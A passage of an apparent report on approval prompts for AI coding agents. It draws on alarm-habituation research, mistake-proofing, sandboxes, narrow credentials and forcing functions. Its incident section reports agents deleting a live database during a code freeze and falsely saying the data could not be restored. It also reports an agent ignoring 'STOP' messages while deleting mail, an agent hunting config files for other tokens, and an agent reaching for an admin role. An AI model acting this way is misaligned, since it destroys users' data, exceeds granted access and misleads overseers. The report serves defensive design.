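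The table shows that people in both browsers clicked through certificate warnings far more often than malware or phishing warnings, as we would expect if people ignore warnings they distrust. Malware and phishing warnings are almost never wrong. Certificate warnings can signal an attacker on the network, but a badly configured server also triggers them, and Weinberger and Felt believe bad configuration is a much more common cause.

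In Chrome, the most common certificate error was also the one people dismissed most readily. It accounted for 56% of certificate warnings, and users clicked through it 81.8% of the time, about half of them within 1.7 seconds. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of warnings, and users clicked through those 57.4% of the time, about half of them within 2.7 seconds. Akhawe and Felt take this difference as a sign of warning fatigue. They also mention another possible explanation, that people expect the common error because it appears on every visit to an affected site, whereas an expired certificate surprises them on a site that used to work.

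At least part of the large gap between the browsers arose because Firefox remembered a user's decision to proceed, and Chrome at that time did not. Akhawe and Felt give the example of a person who turns back from one faulty site and visits a second one nine times. With the same behavior, that person would see two warnings in Firefox and click through one, a rate of 50%, but would see ten in Chrome and click through nine, a rate of 90%.

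Google then changed how Chrome's certificate warning looked and how the browser stored users' decisions about it. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes a redesign with plainer text, a bright blue button for going back to safety, and an option to proceed that was hidden in an "Advanced" section. After its release, the share of warnings that people heeded rose from 37% to 62%. The team's surveys found that people still didn't understand the warning much better, so the visual steering probably caused most of the increase. Steering pushes people away from harmless sites as well as dangerous ones, so in terms of approval prompts, it probably raised both the catch rate and the wrongful-denial rate. Nobody could measure either rate, because the browser can't tell which certificate warnings are real.

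Weinberger and Felt randomly assigned Chrome users to one of six policies in a field experiment with 1.6 million warnings. The policies stored a user's decision to proceed past a warning for anything from a single browser session to three months. People heeded between 56% and 70% of warnings, depending on the policy. Some of that range could come from counting fewer repeats rather than from closer reading, as in the example of the two sites. The researchers also tracked how often people who had proceeded past a warning later turned back from the same one. They called this regret and treated it as a sign that storing the decision for a long time would have preserved a mistake. An "always allow" button on an agent's prompt also risks preserving a mistake, and the permission it grants usually has no expiry date.

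The main evidence against blaming habituation also comes from browsers. Malkin and Egelman (2018), in *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings*, surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users about real warnings they had just seen. People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, the reasons depended on context, and no single failure such as habituation dominated. This is some evidence against the idea that people ignore warnings for one simple reason. But measuring habituation takes something other than a survey, because people can't easily report a loss of attention they didn't notice, and someone who clicked by reflex can still give a sensible reason a moment later.

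### Brain scans and warnings that change their look

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while showing them security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply by the second time a person saw a warning, and fell further after that. It dropped less for "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time they are shown.

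Much of the same group, including Vance and Jenkins, then followed 15 people over five days for *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), scanning their brains daily while tracking their eyes. Each day the participants saw 20 warnings four times each, unchanged, and another 20 in four variants: with a warning symbol, on a red background, with a jiggle, or with a zoom. The researchers mixed in pictures of ordinary software, including 20 new ones a day. The new pictures let them separate habituation, which should weaken the brain's response only to things it has seen before, from tiredness, which should weaken its response to everything.

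Participants habituated to the warnings, both within a day and across the week. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the overall decline. Attention declined more slowly for the warnings that changed. Participants only rated how severe each warning was, so the experiment couldn't show whether habituation would have led to worse decisions.

In the group's field experiment, students visited an app store that the researchers had built. Each weekday for three weeks, they chose three apps to install on their own phones and rank. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told students never to accept four permissions, such as permission to delete their photos or charge their credit card, and had used a quiz to check that students knew them. The analysis covered 102 students, who saw a total of 7,248 permission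 screens, 2,695 of which contained a forbidden permission.

At the start, students rejected 87% of the risky apps. After three weeks, the group whose screen always looked the same rejected 55%, while the group whose screen kept changing rejected 76%.

Ordinary tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because students saw fewer than five screens a day. Distrust doesn't fit very well either, since more than a third of the screens contained something forbidden, although students may have noticed that nothing bad happened when they accepted it. Rejecting an app also meant finding another, so some students probably got bored with the study. But both groups had the same reasons to be bored, and the changing look still prevented 21 points of a 32-point fall. Habituation to the screen's appearance therefore seems to account for about two-thirds of the fall, and the rest could have any cause.

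Vance and colleagues analyzed only the risky requests, so their published analysis doesn't show whether the jiggling and flipping screens also made students reject more harmless apps.

### The horn that train drivers cancelled

British trains carry a device called the Automatic Warning System (AWS). As a train approaches a signal, a bell sounds in the cab if the line is clear. If the signal is at caution or danger, a horn sounds instead, and the brakes come on unless the driver presses a button. Pressing it also silences the horn and leaves a black-and-yellow disc on display as a reminder.

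The designers assumed that a driver who pressed the button had understood the warning. In a crash at Purley in 1989, the driver must have cancelled two warnings on the way to a red signal, but braked too late. In a crash at Watford Junction in 1996, the driver acknowledged two warnings but didn't brake for the red signal. *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, by McLeod, Walker and colleagues, discusses both crashes and quotes a 1965 book that foresaw the problem. The book's author noted that a driver in dense traffic passes one yellow signal after another and cancels a warning at each, and that this might decay into "a reflex action that loses its full meaning".

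Habituation in the strict sense is only part of what went wrong, because the horn still attracted attention. In an eye-tracking study that McLeod and colleagues cite, drivers were often looking elsewhere when the horn sounded, and it drew their eyes back. The drivers at Purley and Watford heard it and responded, but with a practiced hand movement. This is a habit, a learned action that a cue triggers, and a louder or stranger horn might only have triggered it more reliably.

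The horn also carried too little information, because it sounded the same for a yellow signal, which means be ready to slow down, as for a red one, which means stop. Drivers had to work out the meaning from their knowledge of the route and what the last few signals had shown. If a signal had changed to clear in time on every recent trip, they expected it to do so again. McLeod and colleagues also surveyed 277 drivers, and many answers suggested that drivers knew they couldn't always trust a warning.

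Queensland's railways used the same design. Their automatic warning system gave the same alarm for every restricted signal, including red ones. Australia's transport safety investigators reported in ATSB's *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)* that this could lead to habituation and made the system less effective. They closed that issue as "partially addressed". They described the same weakness again in ATSB's *Automatic warning system alert limitations* and closed that issue as "not addressed".

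Britain later added the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which automatically applies the brakes when a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. The driver can't prevent this by cancelling a warning. The horn stayed in use alongside TPWS, and RSSB's *AWS and TPWS Handbook* (2015) contains instructions on both for drivers and signallers.

With automatic braking, drivers no longer had to react correctly before the danger, but they still had to decide what to do after the train stopped. According to Global Railway Review's *Better safety, not more safety*, so many trains stopped without good reason during one period that drivers got into the habit of resetting the system and driving on without calling the signaller. One driver did this after the system had stopped the train for passing a red signal, just where two tracks merged into one. An alert signaller used a radio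 to prevent a head-on collision. The false alarms had made resetting the system a reflex, as pressing the cancel button had been before. Users could form the same habit with an agent that blocks dangerous commands but lets them override the block with one familiar keystroke.

### Which findings apply to agents

An agent's prompts differ from most of these alarms because the requests vary and arise from a task the user set.

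Changing what a prompt says doesn't seem to be enough to keep people attentive. In the app-store experiment, everyone saw different permissions from one app to the next, yet the group whose screen design stayed the same still got much worse at rejecting the forbidden ones. Vance and colleagues also cite an online experiment by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, who showed people the same dialog in rapid succession and then changed its message. Only 14% of people noticed the change immediately. People seem to habituate to the dialog box as well as to the words in it, and most agents use the same box for every command.

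The user's own task probably makes the problem worse. A browser warning interrupts someone, and a clinical alert flags an order the clinician has just written, but an agent's prompt looks like the next step toward what the user asked for. Like a train driver who knows the route, the user expects a certain next step and interprets the prompt accordingly. A developer who has asked for a cleanup expects to see a command that deletes something. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed inside the folder they had been given and still did more than anyone had asked, so users can't always spot overreach by looking for an unfamiliar location. Denying a request is also more disruptive than leaving a website, because the agent then has to stop or find another way to do the work.

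Distrust should be the effect that carries over most strongly from alarms to prompts. Even a poor alarm sounds because something has detected a possible problem, but a prompt that appears before every command doesn't depend on detecting anything, so it gives the user no reason to think that this command is more dangerous than the last.

Technical skill may not help much. Firefox users on Linux are probably more technical than most, but Akhawe and Felt found that they clicked through 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for users on Windows. Linux offers no extra protection against phishing that would justify ignoring the warnings.

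The closest evidence from work with agents concerns code review, in which a person decides whether to accept a finished change to a project. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes written by AI agents, with 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on the code. Over the same months, approval of changes written by humans in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

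Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this best, because reviewers who simply trusted the agents more would have kept inspecting the code as closely. But the number of comments depends on how many problems the code has as well as how hard reviewers look, so better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers were just as attentive. The agents did receive updates during the study. However, approval rose with a reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date, which suggests that better agents were not the only cause. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't settle the question. The median response time also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably time in a queue.

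Changing a prompt's appearance is the remedy with the best experimental support, but it may be the least likely to work here. The students saw about 71 permission screens each in three weeks. A developer who gets 200 prompts in an eight-hour day reaches that number before lunch, and would see each of the experiment's 16 variants about a dozen times a day. Nobody has shown that the benefit survives such exposure. Random variation also makes it harder to use appearance to convey meaning. The British horn needed a different sound for red, and an agent's interface needs a distinct look for commands that could destroy a team's work. A red background can't mark a request to delete branches if it also appears at random on requests to list files.

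## Mistake-proofing, from factories to agent permissions

Redesigned prompts and less frequent alarms still depend on someone paying attention at the right moment. Mistake-proofing aims to make a process safe even when nobody is paying attention. Shigeo Shingo, an industrial engineer who worked on Toyota's production system, developed the idea in Japanese factories. He criticized supervisors who told workers to be more careful, writing that they expected people to work "as if they possessed divine infallibility" (quoted in Lean Blog's *Poka-Yoke and Shigeo Shingo*, 2024).

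Shingo first called his approach "foolproofing". Around 1963, a car-body maker installed a device to stop workers from welding seat parts on backwards, and a part-time employee burst into tears because she thought the device meant she was a fool. Shingo changed the name to *poka-yoke*, from *poka*, an inadvertent mistake that anyone can make.

### Springs, nuts and the timing of a check

One of Shingo's early examples was a switch with two push buttons, each with a spring underneath. Workers sometimes forgot a spring. The remedy was to have the worker count two springs into a small dish before starting. A spring left in the dish at the end showed that the switch was incomplete, and the worker could fix it at once. Grout and Downs use the example in *A Brief Tutorial on Mistake-proofing, Poka-Yoke, and ZQC* to explain Shingo's distinction between errors and defects. Forgetting the spring is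 an error, and catching it in time keeps it from causing a defect, which here is the faulty switch.

The timing of the check therefore matters. Judgment inspection, which sorts finished goods into good and bad, comes last, and Shingo warned against relying on it. Feedback comes faster when workers check their own output or the output of the person before them. Shingo's ideal was source inspection, which checks before an operation starts that the conditions for doing it properly are in place.

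General Motors had a machine that welded nuts to sheet-metal panels. The nuts were fed in from underneath, where the operator couldn't see them, and if the feed jammed, the machine ran anyway. Sometimes nobody noticed a missing nut until the car was welded together and a bolt had nothing to screw into. The company drilled a hole through the electrode that held the nut and ran an insulated wire through it. Current flowed only when the wire touched a nut, and the machine wouldn't run without that current.

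An approval prompt appears before the action, as a source inspection would, but answering it is closer to judgment inspection, because the person receives a finished command and sorts it into good or bad. Source inspection of an agent would instead mean checking the conditions it works under, such as whether an agent tidying up one developer's laptop needs a working login for the team's server.

Git already has a check like this for local branches. Its ordinary delete command fails if the branch contains unmerged work, and the developer has to use a different form of the command to force the deletion. The command that deletes a branch on a server has no such check.

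Shingo also distinguished control devices, which stop the process when something is wrong, from warning devices, which only signal it. The wire at General Motors is a control device because it keeps the welding machine idle until there is a nut. A buzzer would be a warning device, which Shingo accepted where the fault did little harm or where a control was too difficult or expensive to build. An approval prompt halts the agent, but any "yes" restarts it even if nothing has changed, so in practice it works more like a warning. Wayne, who writes about software engineering, notes that the American workplace-safety agency OSHA counts automated warnings as administrative controls, which change people's behavior, rather than engineering controls, which change the technology.

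By this standard the dish of springs is a weak device too. Baudin (2014), in *Using Poka-Yoke Techniques for Early Defect Detection*, objects that it adds a step, doesn't physically prevent the mistake, and is easy for a new or hurried worker to skip. He argues that real mistake-proofing adds no labor, because people will bypass any device that does as soon as there is an emergency. A reader who had discussed the method with Shingo in 1989 replied that this condition was implicit in the method from the start. Approval prompts fall well short of it, since they can add labor 200 times a day and many users bypass them.

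Shingo's devices detect trouble by three methods, and each has a software equivalent that doesn't depend on knowing what the user wanted:

| Method | In a factory | For an agent that deletes branches |
|---|---|---|
| Contact: check a physical feature | A wire touches the nut | Stop any deletion addressed to the team's server |
| Fixed value: check a number | Two springs leave the dish | Stop any command that deletes more than three branches |
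| Motion step: check that the prescribed steps took place | A machine won't release a part until the worker has finished every step | Refuse to delete a branch until a backup exists |

### Connectors that fit only their partner

Hospitals use mistake-proofing where a wrong connection can kill someone. *Thin Air* (Gaba, 2004) describes the devices that protect patients from being given the wrong gas. The wall outlet for each gas has a different diameter, so an oxygen hose won't fit the air outlet. Each gas cylinder has a pattern of holes that must match the pins on its regulator, the valve that lowers the gas's pressure.

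Gaba, an anesthesiologist, once asked for an oxygen cylinder to move a critically ill patient. The nurse brought carbon dioxide by mistake and complained that the regulator wouldn't fit. Ventilating the patient with carbon dioxide would quickly have caused a cardiac arrest, and the error would have been hard to spot once the cylinder was under the bed. The pins on the fitting prevented the wrong connection without anyone having to be attentive.

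On another occasion, someone brought Gaba a carbon dioxide cylinder with a carbon dioxide regulator already attached. The pins and holes matched, so the connector offered no protection. Gaba avoided the mistake only by noticing the cylinder's gray color.

The protection also ends at the flowmeter. Gaba discusses a 73-year-old woman with failing lungs who received compressed air instead of oxygen until a respiratory therapist noticed. She died the next day of an infection that was probably severe enough to kill her anyway. The flowmeter for each gas can be made to fit only its own outlet, but the tubing to the patient fits any flowmeter. Staff can even attach a green adapter, the color for oxygen, to an air flowmeter. Many hospitals have removed this kind of air flowmeter. Others found that hard because they would need more storage space and more effort whenever a patient did need air.

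Feeding tubes pose a similar danger, since liquid food can kill a patient if it enters a vein. Feeding tubes and intravenous lines long used the same connector, the Luer. An international standard, ISO 80369-3, now specifies a feeding-tube connector designed not to fit a Luer. An adapter between old and new equipment can undo that protection.

Gaba's cases show how such connectors work, but not how many errors they prevent, because the cases include no counts. He writes that nobody knows even how often staff swap air and oxygen. When a regulator won't fit, staff usually go back to the storeroom for another one without filing an incident report.

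### Four ways to limit an agent

An agent's closest equivalent to a connector is a limit that another program enforces regardless of what the model writes. That program may be the host application, the operating system or the service the agent is calling. The table shows how four such limits would affect the branch deletion, both when the developer meant to delete only local copies and when they meant to delete the server's.

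| Limit | If the developer meant local copies | If the developer meant the server's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox without network access | The command can't reach the server, so the team's branches survive | The developer has to run the command outside the sandbox |
| Login that can't delete server branches | The server refuses the command | Someone with wider rights has to do it |
| Rule that always refuses server deletions | The host blocks the command | The developer has to run it by hand |
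| List of actions that never need a prompt | Listing branches runs freely, but the deletion still goes to a reviewer | The same, and the reviewer should approve |

The first three protect the branches even from a developer who would have pressed Enter without reading. The fourth removes prompts for harmless actions, so the remaining ones are more likely to matter, but it prevents nothing by itself.

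Anthropic calls sandboxes safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network or the user's own machine breaks the isolation. Most factory devices take less work to maintain. Shingo, in *Zero Quality Control*, gives 112 examples, most of which cost less than $100 to install. A sandbox that blocks the network would also block a developer's ordinary uploads, so many developers would soon allow network access.

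Narrow credentials cause less disruption, but the service has to separate the permissions an agent needs from those it shouldn't have. On GitHub, a popular host for shared projects, permission to upload to a branch normally includes permission to delete it, so the team also needs a server rule to protect its branches. A narrow credential also helps only if the agent can't find a broader one. In one incident that Anthropic describes, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In another, the company asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing, and the automated reviewer stopped the agent when it tried to use a role with full administrative control.

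Some actions can be off limits altogether. Anthropic says its automated reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave the mode that uses the reviewer or run the command personally. This is stricter than an approval prompt, but it still relies on a model, which may fail to recognize the action. A rule that matches the text of a command doesn't rely on a model, but it can miss the same action written another way. For example, Git accepts both `git push origin --delete old-branch` and `git push origin :old-branch` to delete the same branch, and a rule that looks for the word "delete" would miss the second.

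Lists of actions that never need a prompt are useful when they contain only actions that can do little harm. Claude Code's automated mode runs read-only tools, such as file reading and text search, without review. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can inspect them later through version control. But users often write much broader rules. Anthropic found that 43% of active command-line users had a rule allowing anything that runs through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice allows almost any command. The automated mode ignores these rules. A rule that allows every `git push` would be just as risky in the branch deletion case, because it would also allow the deletion.

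### Known errors and open-ended ones

General Motors knew exactly which error it wanted to stop, and a wire could detect a physical feature of the nut. Grout and Downs say mistake-proofing works well against oversights and omissions. Overreach differs from these errors because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might add to its task.

Often the command itself is also valid. A user at Anthropic told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the closest matching name on a shared computing cluster. That job could have been someone else's. The parts of the delete command were consistent with each other, just as the carbon dioxide cylinder matched its regulator.

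The same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its target. Anthropic gives the example of a `git push`, which is routine if it goes to the team's private project but a leak if the project is public. Prisma, which makes database software, describes commands that change a database to match the current code and delete whatever no longer fits. This is convenient during development, but on a live database it can destroy customers' data. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, a solo developer recounts how one `terraform destroy`, a command that removes computing resources, took down everything. The developer hadn't seen the point of keeping development and production in separate projects. Amazon still had a copy of the deleted backup, but took 24 hours to make it available.

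These cases count against devices that are supposed to recognize bad commands, but much less against devices that limit the damage a command can do. An anesthesia machine can't detect whether the anesthesiologist meant to turn down the oxygen, but modern machines make it impossible to select a mixture with less than 25% oxygen, so turning the wrong knob in a crisis doesn't suffocate the patient. In the same way, a server can block the deletion of protected branches without having to interpret "clean up." If the agent works on a copy of the data, or the user can undo its changes, a misjudged command wastes some time but doesn't destroy the data.

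Narrowing an agent's access can help a lot when people are inattentive. Suppose again that two dangerous actions come up in a day of 200 prompts, and that the developer catches 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did. About 1.7 would go through. If narrower access made one of the two impossible, about 0.9 would go through, assuming the other was no harder to catch. To get the same result by paying more attention, the developer would have to catch about 57% of dangerous actions, more than four times the original rate.

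This reply works best when the agent has more access than its task requires, because someone can then remove the excess without hindering the task. But a developer who wants old branches removed from the server has to give the agent, or someone, the power to remove the wrong ones. A sandbox also doesn't help with an email that must go out or a payment that must reach a real seller. Approval prompts are still needed so that someone can judge requests for such actions, but there should be far fewer of them.

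### An instruction is not a control

Many users try to limit an agent by telling it what not to do. Two well-documented incidents show how this can fail.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding platform Replit's AI agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent's instructions included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission." On the ninth day of the project, Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

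According to SaaStr's own account, the agent kept changing code during the freeze despite eleven warnings in capital letters. Those warnings may not all have concerned the freeze, because in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin mentions them after complaining about invented records. The agent could reach the live data because the development version of the app used the same database, which Lemkin hadn't realized. The platform also had no way to enforce a freeze. Lemkin tried another freeze on July 20, and the agent violated it seconds after he posted online that nobody could enforce one.

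The agent told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data, but the platform's rollback feature worked. It also said it had "panicked" (Fortune, 2025). This is weak evidence of the cause, because models can give plausible but false explanations of their behavior. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin hadn't published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and thought "production" a grand word for a quickly built pet project. That is a fair reason to doubt how serious the loss was. But Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the incident unacceptable and changed the product, so there is little doubt that the agent could delete live data during a freeze.

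The second incident happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who, according to Krebs on Security (2026), was director of safety and alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" lab. Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can control through a messaging app. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her inbox, and added, "don't action until I tell you to." This had worked well on a small test inbox.

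Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to make room for more. Yue says in her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), that compaction lost her original instruction. The agent began deleting mail in bulk. Her screenshots show four messages from her, starting with a question at 6:00 p.m. and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent carried on. She ran to the computer hosting the agent. It stopped only when she killed all its processes there, according to one of her messages in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

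Yue herself blamed compaction, and nobody seems to have tested her explanation. If she is right, the two failures had different causes. Lemkin's agent violated an instruction he had repeated many times, while Yue's agent no longer had her instruction. Better training might make a model more obedient, but it wouldn't help with an instruction the model never receives. In both cases the rule was only text in a conversation, which could influence what the model wrote next but couldn't block a tool call. Yan cites Yue's case to make the same point, and adds that once an agent is running by itself, a person may step in too late. Yue's attempts to stop the agent were also just messages, so they couldn't block a tool call either.

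Yue could have used a control with little inconvenience, because she had asked only for suggestions. Google offers a read-only permission for Gmail, which would have let the agent search the inbox and draw up its list. Google's servers would have rejected every deletion, whatever had happened to her instruction.

Replit chose a control after Lemkin's incident. Masad announced that the company was separating development databases from live ones "to prevent this categorically". According to Replit's documentation, the agent now can't modify the live database and reads its data from a read-only copy. Separating the databases wouldn't enforce a code freeze, and SaaStr doubted that a new planning-only mode would either. But the separation would have protected Lemkin's records without anyone having to notice a dangerous command.

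The agent can still affect the live database in one way. When a user publishes a new version of an app, changes that the agent made to the structure of the development database carry over to the live one. Replit flags any that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. A careless answer can still lose data, because Replit drops the data in a renamed column unless the user confirms that it is the same column.

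## Forcing functions and the cost of friction

Replit's last safeguard depends on the user reading the warning before approving a change to a live database. Some decisions will always depend on a person, and an interface can try to make that person stop and look before approving. A forcing function is a constraint that keeps someone from proceeding until they have done a required step. It works by adding friction (time, effort and interruption), and people tend to find a way around it when there is too much.

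### Interlocks, lock-ins and lockouts

Donald Norman described three kinds of forcing function in *The Design of Everyday Things*. An interlock makes steps happen in the right order. A microwave oven won't run until someone closes the door, and opening the door cuts the power. A lock-in stops people from ending an activity too early, as when a word processor displays a prompt about unsaved work before it closes. A lockout keeps people away from something dangerous. In some public buildings, a gate across the stairs at ground level stops people fleeing a fire from running down into the basement.

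In the branch deletion example, a rule that blocks deletion of a branch until a backup exists is an interlock, and a login without permission to delete branches is a lockout. Lock-ins need more care with agents. It makes sense to keep an agent from quitting a half-finished task, such as moving data between two databases, but the user must still be able to stop the agent at any moment.

All of these control what can happen without requiring people to think. A driver who has to press the brake before shifting out of park can do it while distracted, and the car still won't lurch forward. A cognitive forcing function is meant to make the person think before deciding. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a "diagnostic time-out", and asking a doctor to rule out an alternative explicitly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, describe such measures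 as ways to disrupt quick, rule-of-thumb judgments at the time of the decision.

Software can check whether a backup exists, but not whether somebody has thought about an action. The most it can do is require a response that is hard to give without thinking. An "Are you sure?" prompt blocks the next step until the person responds, but they can respond with one click, without knowing what that click will do.

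### Three ways to confirm

On the morning of January 13, 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false official warning of an incoming ballistic missile. A supervisor at the state's emergency agency had started an unannounced drill at a change of shift, using a recording that included both "exercise, exercise, exercise" and the words "this is not a drill." An officer on the incoming shift chose the live alert from a menu. A confirmation prompt read, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" The officer clicked yes, and the agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones.

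The officer later said in a written statement that the attack had seemed real, according to the Federal Communications Commission, which investigated. Early reports had instead described a slip, in which the officer picked the wrong item from the menu. If the officer believed the attack was real, the error was a mistake rather than a slip, and the confirmation question could not have helped, because the officer would have been sure. The question might have caught a slip, but it was poorly designed even for that, because the commission found that the software used the same wording for tests as for live alerts, so staff had practiced saying yes to it in every drill.

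GitHub requires anyone deleting a repository (a project's files and history) to type its name. This should stop most people who clicked "delete" by reflex or had the wrong browser tab open. It helps less when people are mistaken about which project they want, because the dialog displays the name they have to type. In 2022, Jakub Roztočil, the creator of the programming tool HTTPie, confused two similarly named repositories and made the project's main one private instead of a nearly empty one. GitHub also asks for the name before such a change. The project permanently lost about 54,000 "stars", the bookmarks by which users follow it. Roztočil complained afterwards that the dialog looked the same for an empty project as for one with ten years of history.

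Number matching comes from login security. Many companies ask staff to confirm each login on their phones. If the phone shows only an "approve" button, an attacker with a stolen password can keep sending requests until the person gives in, which is how someone broke into Uber in 2022. With number matching, the login screen shows a two-digit number that the person has to type into the phone. Someone who hasn't tried to log in has no number to type, however tired or distracted they are. Microsoft made number matching compulsory for approvals in its authenticator app in 2023. An attacker can still get around it by phoning the victim and reading out the number, or by building a fake login page that displays it.

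| Confirmation | What the person must supply | Protection against a slip | Protection against a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | Another click | Weak, and weaker with practice | None |
| Typing a repository's name | A name that the dialog displays | Good, unless the person pastes it | Only if typing the name makes the person notice the error |
| Number matching | A number from the login screen | Good | Good, unless the attacker passes on the number |

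Number matching is the strongest of these because the number comes from somewhere other than the request. This is hard to copy in an agent's interface because the user did start the agent, and the same model usually writes both the command and its description. A server's own count of the branches with unmerged work would be closer to an independent number.

### A drug alert that blocked the order

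Brian Strom and colleagues ran a randomized trial at two academic medical centers in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007 to test what happens when software actually blocks people. The trial concerned warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that research had shown to matter, so the alert deserved much more attention than most.

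The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to the hospitals' existing practice, in which a pharmacist intervened, or to a "nearly hard stop". The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. Clinicians dropped the order after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the nearly hard stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the existing practice group.

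Merely requiring a response seems to achieve much less. *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010) compared an alert that clinicians had to answer with a commercial one they could ignore, both concerning warfarin and a group of common painkillers. Requiring a response changed prescribing no more than the ordinary alert did. The two trials involved different drugs and comparison groups, so they don't isolate the effect of the block, but the contrast fits what happened in Hawaii.

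The ethics board stopped the first trial after six months because four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had waited too long for drugs they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine reports that none of the four came to harm. The board had at first rejected the trial because the block seemed so certain to work that denying it to the comparison group looked unethical.

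At the other group's rate, clinicians in the blocked group would have dropped about 26 orders. They dropped 85 more, and the researchers found four clinically important delays, or about one for every 21 extra orders dropped. This may be worthwhile if many of those 85 patients would otherwise have bled, but the trial measured orders, not bleeding. It also counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician didn't reorder the drug within ten minutes, even if the clinician had wrongly given up on a necessary drug. The equivalent for approval prompts would be to count every denial as a prevented error, even when the action should have been approved.

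An agent's work can usually wait longer than a sick person can. If a developer takes until tomorrow to delete some old branches, nobody suffers. But delay does harm when an agent is trying to undo a bad software release and customers can't log in, as it does when a patient is waiting for an antibiotic. A confirmation designed to be inconvenient would prolong the outage. Penn's hospitals later replaced the block with a call from a pharmacist, who could discuss whether to change the prescription. About 300 patients a year still received both drugs, in some cases for good reason.

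### Making people look and making people think

A forcing function can direct people's attention to the part of a request that matters. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, paid people online to review games. The third game's website, which the researchers secretly ran, showed what looked like a Windows dialog asking to install Microsoft software. For some participants, the publisher's name was "Miicr0s0ft". The researchers tried several ways of emphasizing the name, including revealing it letter by letter over four seconds, requiring participants to sweep the mouse across it, and making them retype it with pasting disabled. These measures blocked only the "install" button, and only once the participant moved the mouse toward it, so they didn't slow down anyone who declined.

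The researchers' preferred designs cut the share of people who chose the riskier option by up to half. In another experiment, participants first dismissed the same dialog many times while its highlighted field contained nothing useful. When the field changed to include information they needed, people whose dialog had forced them to attend to it were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those with a plain dialog. Forcing therefore still had some effect on people who had got used to the dialog. These results all depended on a clue that was visible in one known field. In the branch deletion, the developer may look at the word "origin", the usual name for the shared server, and still think the command is fine.

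Buçinca and colleagues tried to make people think harder about an AI's advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants immediately saw its suggestion and an explanation. Others had to click to see the suggestion, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds, all of which the researchers treated as cognitive forcing.

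When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs picked the right ingredient 27% of the time, compared with 8% for those who saw the suggestion immediately. But people working without any AI got 49% of the same questions right, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to wrong suggestions. Across all the questions, forcing made almost no difference, with 57% correct against 56%.

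If forcing helped when the AI was wrong but not overall, it must have hurt a little when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which forcing reduces reliance on both bad and good advice. This matters more for approval prompts than for meals, because the AI in the experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, and agents are likely to request dangerous actions much less often. On a day with 2 dangerous requests and 198 safe ones, shifts of the same size would stop one more dangerous action every two or three days and block about ten more safe ones every day. The exact numbers would probably differ for another task, but they are a reason not to put cognitive forcing on every prompt.

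Participants also tended to like and trust the more protective designs less. The benefits were uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking got 11% of the complete answers right with forcing, up from 2%. For everyone else the figure rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Questions about an agent's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing functions in a setting much closer to an agent's plan mode. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analyzing reviews of an app, each with an AI's plan and a draft based on it. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. After a first look, one group had to pick a step and identify an assumption behind it. A second group picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone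 then wrote feedback on the plan and draft.

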